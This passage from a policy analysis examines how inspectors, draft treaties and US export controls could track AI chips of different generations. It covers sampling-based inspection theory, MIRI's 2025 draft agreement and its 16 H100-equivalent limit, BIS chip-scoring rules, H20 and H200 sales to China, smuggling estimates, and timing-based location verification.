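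Each additional check on a generation adds less protection than the one before. The first 25 Ampere checks raise the detection probability from zero to 95%, and the next 25 can add at most five percentage points. Avenhaus and the mathematician D. Marc Kilgour studied how one inspector should divide effort between two parties. According to the summary in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), the inspector should spread the effort when returns diminish in this way, but choose one party at random and concentrate on it when returns increase.

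Returns to effort could increase for old chips, at least at first, because inspectors might have to spend months building records of A100 owners before any check was useful. The theory would then favour picking a generation at random, investing heavily in it and keeping the choice secret. In either case, it doesn't support a standing policy of watching only the newest chips, because the violator can predict it.

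Avenhaus also calculates how high the detection probability must be to deter a violation. Let d be what a state gains from an undetected violation and b what it loses if inspectors catch it. The state will comply if the probability of escape is below b ÷ (b + d). With a 5% chance of escape, cheating is worthwhile only for a state that values success at more than 19 times the penalty. Under the ordinary lottery, which has an 85% chance of detecting a violation involving Hopper chips, the threshold is about 5.5 times. If inspectors ignore Ampere, a state with enough A100s will cheat for any gain, because it expects no penalty. Nobody can measure d and b precisely for a government that believes its security depends on AI, so these ratios are more useful for comparing inspection plans than for predicting what a particular state will do.

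The equal-protection rule assumes that d is the same whichever chips the violator uses, but it may differ, since a secret run on old hardware uses more electricity and is harder to manage. Avenhaus reports that when violations are more profitable in some groups than in others, inspectors should put more effort into the more profitable groups. The adjustment for chips would probably be small. Suppose that success with Hopper chips is worth ten times the penalty, but success with Ampere chips is worth only five times. The two are equally unattractive if inspectors let the chance of escape on Ampere rise from 5% to about 9%, which reduces the Ampere checks from 25 to 20.

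### How well the assumptions hold

The H100-equivalents in the example treat three A100s as roughly one H100. This overstates the A100's value if the violator trains on H100s at 8 bits, since an A100 is then worth only 0.16 of an H100. With T still at 100,000 H100s, now running at 8 bits, Ampere needs 12 checks instead of 25, so inspectors who used the 16-bit figure would make 13 unnecessary checks out of 118. The opposite mistake is worse, because if inspectors make only 12 Ampere checks and the violator trains at 16 bits, the chance of detecting a violation on Ampere chips falls to about 77%.

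The grouping of chips in racks and halls matters much more. A random sample of 118 chips could require 118 trips. Inspectors could instead make 12 trips and check about ten chips on each, but they would detect the violation only 26% of the time if the secret run occupied entire halls, as it probably would. In that case, if one chip in a hall is part of the run, its neighbours are too, so inspectors learn little more from ten checks in the same hall than from one. To keep the probability of detection at 95%, they have to draw a hall 118 times, with chances proportional to computing power, and check at least one random chip after each draw. Checking more chips per visit would still help, because the violator might be using only part of a hall. Return requests avoid the problem, since the owner ships the chips and inspectors can draw each one separately.

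Grouping can also give a violator a reason to take from more than one group. In an example from Bevill and colleagues, a uranium enrichment plant holds 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, and inspectors measure 44 of them. The violator almost empties one cylinder, which supplies 80% of the material needed for a bomb, and takes the rest from the depleted uranium. Inspectors have only an 11.2% chance of detecting this. To take everything from the enriched uranium, the violator would have to tamper with a second cylinder. A single H100 is a hundred-thousandth of T, so a violator who collects individual chips gains nothing comparable by mixing groups. A violator who takes over whole halls might gain a little.

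The proposal also assumes that inspectors choose the sample freely and see the real chips. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) allowed for a party that tampers with the population from which inspectors draw. In 2026, for example, American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the scheme used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

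An inspector who only reads serial numbers would pass such a copy every time, so q would be zero and no number of checks would be enough. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and look for signs of tampering with the labels. For stronger proof, the inspector can have the chip switched on and verify its identity with a cryptographic key. This takes longer, so they suggest reading serial numbers first and using the key for confirmation.

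Exempt sites cause the same problem as fake chips. If a government keeps its military data centres off the list and they hold 100,000 H100-equivalents, it can carry out the whole violation there and still pass every inspection elsewhere.

The calculation depends most of all on a complete registry. Suppose a violator has unregistered A100s equivalent to 50,000 H100s, which is about 158,000 chips, or 6% of the Ampere stock at the end of 2024. The violator then has to divert only another 50,000 H100-equivalents from registered chips, and the probability that the 118 checks detect this falls from 95% to 78%. Doubling the number of checks would restore the 95%. If the violator has 12% of the Ampere stock unregistered, it needs no registered chips, and inspectors could check every chip in the registry without finding anything wrong.

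## The 2025 draft agreement that sets one limit for all generations

A treaty can make its registry more complete by requiring owners to declare small groups of chips as well as large ones. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose extending this requirement to very small groups. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* summarizes the draft.

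The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require advance approval for runs above 10^22. To enforce this, it would put every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents under international monitoring, with the same limit for every generation. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have to declare such a group, keep it in a monitored facility and accept continuous checks on its use. The draft does not divide inspectors' time by chip age, but it would allow at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) a year in any one country.

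### What the definition covers

The draft agreement doesn't list chip models or set a cutoff by launch date, because its drafters found no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. Inspectors add up the computing power of any group of chips that could train or run AI and compare the total with the limit of 16. An A100 therefore remains covered for as long as it works.

One contributor expected the treaty to also cover NVIDIA's fastest consumer desktop graphics cards, which are often at least a third as fast as its data-centre chips. If each card counts as a third of an H100, an owner could keep 48 of them without declaring them.

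Groups of chips at or below the limit may stay where they are, as long as nobody combines them into larger ones. Governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, which covers the sale of a single B200 but not three A100s or seven V100s. The notes to an earlier version of the draft, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that the drafters expected few loose chips to be missing once governments had catalogued the larger groups. That expectation is more plausible for H100s than for older chips that may have had several owners.

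Under the draft, a broken or surplus chip stays on the register until officials certify its destruction, so an owner cannot remove a chip just by saying it failed. This would be a lot of work for officials. With the five-year average lifespan used earlier, nearly half a million Ampere chips would reach the end of their lives in 2027 alone.

The draft would also ban the design of faster or more efficient AI chips and let the leading governments cap production. Whichever generation was newest when the treaty took effect would stay the newest, and the mix of chips would change only as owners replaced worn-out chips with existing designs.

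### The limit in chips of each generation

At 16-bit precision, the limit equals about 127 V100s, 51 A100s, 7 B200s or 4 Rubin chips. The rule applies only above 16 H100-equivalents, so the table rounds down to the largest group that an owner could leave undeclared. NVIDIA sells many chips in servers of eight, so the last column converts the groups into whole servers.

| Chip | Largest exempt group | Eight-chip servers |
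|---|---|---|
| V100 | 126 | 15 |
| A100 | 50 | 6 |
| H100 | 16 | 2 |
| B200 | 7 | 0 |
| Rubin | 3 | 0 |

A university department that bought one server of eight B200s would have to declare it, while a department running 48 A100s would not have to declare them. The allowance would be even larger for H20s, the slowed-down chips for the Chinese market, at about 107 chips.

The rule treats old and new chips equally by limiting an exempt group to 16 H100-equivalents of computing power, whichever chips it contains. In this respect it resembles compute-weighted sampling, at least as long as 16-bit speed is a good measure of what a chip can do.

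Most of the small sites that owners must declare would contain new chips. If owners had split the 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 into the smallest groups that must be declared, with eight chips each, there would be 425,000 groups. The 2.0 million Ampere chips, in groups of 51, would make at most 39,000. The real numbers are far lower because most chips are in large data centres. Small sites with old chips would be rarer, but each would take longer to count because the smallest group of V100s that must be declared has 127 serial numbers, compared with eight for B200s.

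*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) proposes adding a limit on memory, because older chips such as the A100 have a lot of memory relative to their speed. If the limit were 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, the exemption for the 80-gigabyte A100 would shrink from 50 chips to 16.

### Chips that governments have not yet located

The drafters argue that existing chips are worth tracking down even if new production will soon dwarf them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. Ampere supports their point, since its share collapsed while its total computing power held steady.

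Governments would look for existing chips through compulsory reports, interviews, and manufacturers' and distributors' sales records from the previous few years. Records that go back only to 2022 would miss the original sales of about half of all Ampere chips and nearly all V100s.

The drafters propose to start with the largest sites, monitoring those with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Governments would have two years to find the rest. The treaty text is stricter, since Article V gives each country 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered group. Negotiators would have to choose between the two schedules.

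This timetable does not use age as a criterion, but old chips still tend to come later. The next table applies the timetable to a hall of 5,000 chips.

| Chips in the hall | H100-equivalents | Monitored by |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 630 | Day 100 |
| A100 | 1,600 | Day 10 |
| H100 | 5,000 | Day 10 |
| B200 | 11,400 | Day 1 |
| Rubin | 20,200 | Day 1 |

The delay is short for halls of this size but matters more for small groups of chips, because up to 317 A100s could stay off the register for two years. The notes to the earlier draft acknowledge that a staged introduction gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

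Older chips would also have to move more often. Sites with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would send their chips to larger facilities, where the owners could keep using them remotely. A site with 3,000 A100s falls just below that threshold, while a site with 3,000 Rubin chips has about 12,000 H100-equivalents and could probably keep its chips on site.

Once the chips are in a monitored facility, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and re-run declared work. If these methods did not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. A100s and V100s could easily end up switched off because they keep no trustworthy log. Owners would lose the use of their chips, but inspections would be more effective. Inspectors can use a power meter to tell that a chip is running when it should be off, which is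 easier than recognizing misuse on an A100 that is supposed to be doing permitted work.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, also treat a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort. Their analysis leaves out older chips that lack built-in security, and they say it is an open question whether external sensors could make up for the missing security in every case.

The draft lets inspectors treat sites differently depending on how likely each site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. Large data centres that used to train leading models might get closer monitoring. This is the closest the draft comes to dividing inspection effort among sites, and it would usually direct more of that effort to newer hardware.

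### Restating the limit for low-precision training

The earlier version, in *Article II* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines the H100-equivalent as either 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or a "total processing performance" of 15,840. Total processing performance is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits.

The two readings agree for an H100, since 990 × 16 is 15,840 and the chip is twice as fast at 8 bits. They also agree for a B200. But a Rubin chip is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Its processing performance is 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 bits, so it counts as either 4.0 or 8.8 H100s. An owner could leave three Rubin chips undeclared under the 16-bit reading, but only one under the 8-bit reading.

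The choice of measure affects how long a forbidden training run would take. The drafters set the limit at 16 partly because 16 H100s, training at 8 bits and 50% utilization, would need two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The next table shows the limit under three measures. The third measure compares each chip in its fastest floating-point format with an H100 at 8 bits. The last column shows how long the group of chips that is exempt under the 16-bit measure would need to reach the ceiling if it trained in its fastest format.

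| Chip | Exempt by 16-bit speed | Exempt by highest processing performance | Exempt by fastest format | Years to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 126 | 126 | 253 | 4.0 |
| A100 | 50 | 50 | 101 | 4.1 |
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 2.0 |
| B200 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1.0 |
| B300 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Rubin | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

A limit that looks equal at 16 bits is about twice as strict for A100s as the drafters intended and about three times too loose for Rubin chips. If every exempt group is to stay two years away from the ceiling, an owner could keep 101 A100s but not even one Rubin chip.

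These figures are probably too strict for the new chips, because the chips gained less from 4-bit training in NVIDIA's benchmark than their ratings implied. A treaty organisation would do better to time each new chip on a standard training job and set its conversion ratio from the result.

The draft makes such changes easy to start but also easy to block. A technical body would propose new definitions. If waiting would create a security risk, its director-general could change the size limit immediately, but only for 30 days. Keeping the change longer would require approval from an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. The United States would probably lose the most from a higher rating for Rubin because it owns the most AI computing power. It would be safer to agree on the conversion method before anyone knows whose chips it will penalize.

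### The dispute over 16

One reader of the proposal objected that the limit was far too low. The largest training runs used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the reader gave each H100 a speed of 10^15 operations per second at 50% utilization:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,981 years

A reader suggested a limit of about 64 H100s. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, that many chips would need about 50 years to match the largest existing models. No treaty is likely to last that long, and the training runs for those models had not caused a catastrophe.

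One of the drafters replied that the treaty's ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, 1/500 of the compute used by the run in the objection, and that H100s can train at 8 bits, which doubles their speed. Dividing 1,981 years by 500 and then by two gives about two years, which is the drafters' figure. The two sides agree on the arithmetic, so their dispute is over the ceiling.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the ceiling as a precaution. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, so the team set the ceiling slightly below what developers had used for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two strong models of 2025. The team also expected that any treaty would take one or two years to come into effect, and that better algorithms would make a run of 10^24 FLOP more productive in that time.

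How long 16 H100-equivalents remains a sensible limit depends on whether the accompanying ban on algorithm research works. If the ban failed and the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, less than six years of progress would let 16 H100s match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP by running for two years. To offset that progress, the limit would have to fall to about 5 H100-equivalents after one year and 1.8 after two. A single B200 or six A100s would then exceed it. If the ban worked, the objection would be stronger, because the limit would burden small owners for decades to guard against progress that had stopped.

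The other weakness is that inspectors probably could not monitor groups of 16 H100s reliably. The MIRI Technical Governance Team admits this and says it gave the problem little weight. According to the notes to the earlier draft, sites with 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find, those with 1,000 are uncertain, and those with fewer than 100 are potentially quite difficult. Raising the limit to 64 H100s, or about 203 A100s, would spare inspectors many small sites, but the smallest groups they had to find would still be in the difficult range.

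### Limits in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, three of which limit the processing speed of a group of chips. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10^17 FLOP per second and ban anything above 10^19. Anthony Aguirre would set both limits ten times higher. The table shows how many chips it takes to reach each limit at 16-bit precision.

| Limit (FLOP per second) | Effect | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
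|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^16 (MIRI) | Monitoring | 127 | 51 | 16 | 7 | 4 |
| 10^17 (Miotti) | Licence | 800 | 320 | 101 | 44 | 25 |
| 10^18 (Aguirre) | Licence | 8,000 | 3,200 | 1,010 | 440 | 250 |
| 10^19 (Miotti) | Ban | 80,000 | 32,000 | 10,100 | 4,400 | 2,500 |
| 10^20 (Aguirre) | Ban | 800,000 | 320,000 | 101,000 | 44,000 | 25,000 |

The proposals differ less than these numbers suggest, because Miotti and Aguirre also allow much larger training runs. Both would require a licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP and ban runs above 10^27. At 50% utilization, the largest unlicensed group of chips would take about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP under Miotti's limit and about eight months under Aguirre's. An exempt group under MIRI's draft could reach 10^22 FLOP, the level that requires approval, in about a week. MIRI's limit is the lowest of the three, but Miotti's gives more protection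 against the runs it is meant to control.

Each higher limit in the table excludes more of the old hardware. A limit of 10^17 still covers a fairly modest collection of A100s. At 10^18, the hall of 5,000 A100s needs a licence but a hall of 5,000 V100s does not. To reach 10^19, an owner would have to gather 32,000 A100s in one cluster, nearly 3% of all those likely to survive at the end of 2026, or at least an eighth of the world's remaining V100s. At 10^20, Volta is excluded completely, since fewer than the required 800,000 V100s are left, and Ampere is nearly excluded, because a single cluster would need about a quarter of the surviving chips. Lower precision widens the gap between old and new chips, since fewer than 3,000 Rubin chips reach 10^20 when counted at 4 bits.

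## US export controls and the chips they leave out

Since October 2022, the United States has required exporters to get a licence to sell the fastest AI chips to China. The main US limit applies to each chip separately, so a buyer can collect large numbers of chips that fall just below it, whereas the treaty proposals limit the combined computing power of a group of chips. Although the US government wrote these rules to hold back China's military and its AI industry, not to verify a treaty, they are the one large working example of enforcement aimed at the most powerful chips.

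### How the rules score a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, scores each chip by total processing performance, the speed-times-bits measure that MIRI's draft treaty also uses. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of the controls, quotes the legal definition:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

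MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each operation consists of a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion per second at 16 bits, so its score is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. If a chip scores differently at different precisions, the highest score counts. A Rubin chip's highest score is 140,000.

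The 2022 rule covered chips that scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 scores 4,992, just above the threshold. NVIDIA responded by legally selling China the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says that H800s were on sale for nearly seven months before the US government blocked them. It also says that H800s and H20s made up the vast majority of the NVIDIA chips used for V3 and R1, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

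BIS closed this gap in October 2023. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) presents the change as both a simplification and an expansion. The new rule ignored connection speed and added performance density, the chip's score divided by its silicon area in square millimetres. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the purpose was to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If NVIDIA had split the H100's design into four separate chips, each would score 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have a quarter of the silicon, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would still need a licence.

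According to Export Compliance Daily, the rule's upper tier covers chips that score at least 4,800, and chips that score at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier covers chips that score at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that score at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The next table shows how both versions of the rule apply to NVIDIA's chips, based on their rated speeds and silicon areas.

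| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Covered in 2022 | Covered in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 2.5 | No | No |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | No |

The V100 has never been fast enough for either version, although 77,000 of them could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in a month.

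A fixed score also covers a larger share of new chips every year. Del Sozzo and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's best data-centre chip doubled about every 1.3 years between 2007 and 2025. At that rate, a cut-off set at the speed of the best chip would be a tenth of the new best chip's speed after about four and a half years. BIS has sometimes raised the cut-off, which releases chips it used to restrict, and sometimes left it unchanged, which restricts chips far behind the leading ones.

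### The H20 and the limits of one score

NVIDIA designed the H20 to fall below the thresholds in the 2023 rule. The chip has the same silicon area as the H100 but only 15% of its arithmetic speed. Its score is 1.3% below the 2,400 at which the lower tier starts, and its density is about 9% below the 3.2 at which the rule would have covered it.

According to IFP, the H20 is still 20% faster than the H100 at inference (running a finished model), probably because its memory is faster. A chip that generates text spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and the H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. The 2023 rule set no limit on the size or speed of a chip's memory.

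IFP estimated in spring 2025 that China had about 1 million H20s and that three Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million more, for over $16 billion. The first million equal 150,000 H100s in 16-bit speed, but 1.2 million by IFP's inference figure. Inference performance also matters for training, since developers now use inference to produce training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed.

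The US government did have a rule that depended on how many chips a buyer put together. It prohibited exporting chips, even slower ones, for use in a Chinese supercomputer above a certain size. IFP calculated that the three companies could comply only by spreading the new order over about 500 data centres with fewer than 2,700 H20s each, which it considered unlikely. Soon after IFP published this, NVIDIA disclosed that the government had told it the exports would break the supercomputer rule. This stopped the H20 exports, after about a million of the chips had already passed the rule on single chips.

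The government later approved limited H20 exports, and Chinese regulators then told companies not to buy the chips, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). The report examined the proposed B30A chip, which is half of a B300 and has more than 12 times the H20's score. It argued that a limit on single chips achieves little when buyers can connect more of them. A Chinese laboratory building a training cluster from B30As would pay only about 20% more than an American one using B300s.

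### H200 sales to China

In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. This reversed a ban that had covered chips as fast as the H200 since 2022.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. For chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, the bureau began reviewing license applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 qualifies, but the B200, which scores 36,000, does not, and the B30A would not either. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers.

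An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications before they leave the United States, and it may test a sample it picks from each batch. This is a kind of random inspection, but it happens only once and tests only what the chips can do. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, warn that the licence conditions are hard to audit once the chips are in China. They cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s.

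Far fewer H200s have reached users. Deliveries were negligible in July 2026, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that deliveries had started, with licences for up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

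Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's interim chief executive, as saying on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. NVIDIA had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, several of which had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, but Beijing was restricting imports to protect its own chipmakers. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland.

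Those 600,000 chips have about as much computing power as all the Ampere chips NVIDIA sold up to the end of 2025. Even recent records can be hard to reconcile. If the quarter's $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, less than half the price of an A100. Either NVIDIA booked most of the sales at other times or through other channels, or the estimate of the Hong Kong stock is too high. US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, so the US treats these chips as already in China, although the Chinese government has not let them into the mainland. A treaty registry that recorded only the country of destination could list them twice or miss them.

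### A limit on data centres

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre worldwide that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also requires licences for most exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips.

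Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance of 12,000,000. That is about 758 H100s, 2,404 A100s, 333 B200s or 86 Rubin chips. The threshold is about 47 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but the method is similar because BIS now adds up all the chips in one place that fall under its licensing rules, however fast each one is.

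The new rule also applies to hardware that is already installed. Most export controls take effect when a chip crosses a border, but this one takes effect if a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence.

An operator could try to stay below the 12,000,000 limit by dividing the work among sites. Training a 10^25 FLOP model in 30 days would take about 9,700 H100s, which would need to be spread across 13 sites to keep each just under the limit. BIS anticipated this and counts data centres together if they are networked to share work, but it is less certain that BIS can find such links. Experts consulted by Tang and Tran thought that if a developer could split a job across ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower.

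V100s and H20s probably remain outside the rule no matter how many a data centre has, because the rule applies to chips in the licensing categories defined by the 2023 scores.

### Which chips smugglers buy

Smuggling gives some evidence of which chips rule-breaking buyers value most. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined.

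Researchers base such numbers on known cases. Indictments and news investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, and CNAS and Epoch AI have built statistical models to estimate the rest. The results depend heavily on how much smuggling researchers assume goes undetected. The true total is twice the known total if investigators have found half of the smuggling, and ten times the known total if they have found a tenth. Subtracting 140,000 from 450,000 would be a poor way to measure growth in 2025, because different assumptions could account for much of the difference.

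The totals also do not distinguish between chip generations, which differ widely in computing power. The 450,000 chips would equal about 142,000 H100s if they were all A100s, and about a million if they were all B200s.

C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found much smaller numbers using documents. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) counts 56 restricted NVIDIA chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026, and identifies 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. Kondi says these figures almost certainly understate the trade because they include only chips named in the available records. The 56 chips cost about $30,000 each on average, roughly two to three times the usual price of an A100. They may therefore be Hopper or newer models, but the sample is tiny and illegal sellers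 can charge a premium for any model.

For 2026, IFP assumed that smugglers would take 4% of the chips American companies planned to make, or about 276,000 B300s. By IFP's figures, China's own factories would produce the equivalent of 167,000 B300s. In that scenario, the US acquires about 12 times as much new computing power as China, instead of 31 times. Because the 4% is an assumption, the calculation shows how much smuggling could matter but doesn't measure how common it is.

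### Consumer graphics cards

Gaming graphics cards are another source of computing power, but the 2023 rule excludes many of them. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes an exception that lets exporters ship even cards that score 4,800 or more after notifying BIS, if the maker did not design or market them for data centres.

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is the fullest study of the risk from consumer GPUs. IAPS estimated that a well-funded buyer in China could accumulate hundreds of thousands or even millions of these cards over ten years. High-end cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offer three to six times the rated speed per dollar. But they are much less convenient for large training runs, and IAPS expected data-centre chips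 to be about three times as fast as the cards at that work in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035.

At three cards per H100, a violator would need about 300,000 cards to reach the sampling example's violation threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is within IAPS's range. But IAPS thought such a stockpile would provide at most about a fifth of the computing power China could get from chips it makes itself, so a Chinese government with a secret project would probably start with those chips. Cards are more of a problem for inspectors in countries without a chip industry.

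### What a performance cut-off leaves unrecorded

The record of the controls gives some support to concentrating on new chips. Smugglers risk prison to supply chips above the cut-off, and the Hong Kong stock alone matches the whole Ampere generation. BIS is also too small to examine every sale of an old accelerator. IAPS gives its budget as $191 million, with a request for $223 million in 2025. A high cut-off lets the agency concentrate on the shipments that add the most computing power.

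But smuggling is a biased measure of what a treaty violator would want. Buyers did not have to smuggle H20s before 2025, and under these scores they still do not have to smuggle V100s, so the smuggling estimates omit those buyers. The next table compares the main flows, using the figures above.

| Chips | Number | H100-equivalents at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| H20s in China by spring 2025 | about 1 million | 150,000 |
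| Chips smuggled into China, 2024 and 2025 | over 450,000 | 142,000 to 1 million, depending on the model |
| H200s in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 | 600,000 |

Even on the measure that rates them lowest, the H20s exceed the 100,000 threshold by half, although each chip complied with the 2023 score limits. Most needed no licence, so there is no application to show an inspector who bought them.

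*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the same weakness. The controls depend on somebody being able to check how buyers use chips after the sale and to notice when they combine slower chips into a powerful system, but they provide no means of doing either. The November rule reduces the second problem for chips above the cut-off but not for those below.

The cut-off has also moved too often to serve as the boundary of a registry. The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023, and the H20 needed no licence until 2025. The H200 went from a presumed refusal to case-by-case review in January 2026. A registry built from export licences would omit chips sold while their model was exempt. NVIDIA's sales records and the research that Chinese laboratories publish could fill some of these gaps. *Whack-a-Chip* recommends reading the laboratories' papers and code closely,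 because these sometimes reveal which chips a laboratory used and how it got more work out of the slower ones.

An export agency can accept such gaps because its job is to slow the growth of a rival's computing power, and a missed V100 hardly affects that growth. A treaty inspectorate, however, has to know whether the unrecorded chips add up to a violation. It could use a performance cut-off to decide which halls to visit most often, but it would need to record chips below the cut-off when they are sold, while the seller still knows where they are going.

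## Location verification and the chips that can support it

A sales record goes out of date when somebody moves the chip. Inspectors could revisit to check that it is still there, but for some newer chips they can confirm the rough location over the internet, at very little cost per check. This requires security hardware, which differs between generations and sometimes between two cards of the same model.

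### Timing a signed reply

The chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. The signature shows which chip replied. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. If the reply is fast enough, officials can rule out that the chip is much further away. GPS would work less well because its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

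The limit on distance comes from the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel there and back, so

maximum distance in km = 300 × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. This rules out the island of Hainan in southern China, which is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and anywhere further north. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond, which would put the chip within 1,000 km, but the 1,500 km limit holds whatever the cables are like.

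A smuggler can delay a chip's replies but cannot speed them up, so the chip can seem further away than it is but never nearer. Replies can also be slow for innocent reasons. For example, if the chip takes 5 milliseconds to compute its signature, that adds 750 km to the chip's maximum possible distance.

This is precise enough for export controls, where officials want to know whether a chip sold to Malaysia is in China. Treaty inspectors would also want to know whether a chip declared at one Chinese data centre has moved to a secret one 50 km away. A signal can travel 50 km and back in a third of a millisecond, a difference that ordinary network delays could easily hide. Even with a landmark server inside the declared data centre, a reply after one millisecond would show only that the chip is within 150 km of the server. Like a return request, the check also doesn't show what the chip is computing.

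### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips* (CSET, September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares timed replies, which it calls ping-based location verification, with other methods on whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Feldgoise's interview with Tavenner, only timed replies and physical inspections meet all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software, GPS and estimates based on network connections all fall short on security. The weakness of mail-in inspections counts against the plan, described earlier, to have owners send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy.

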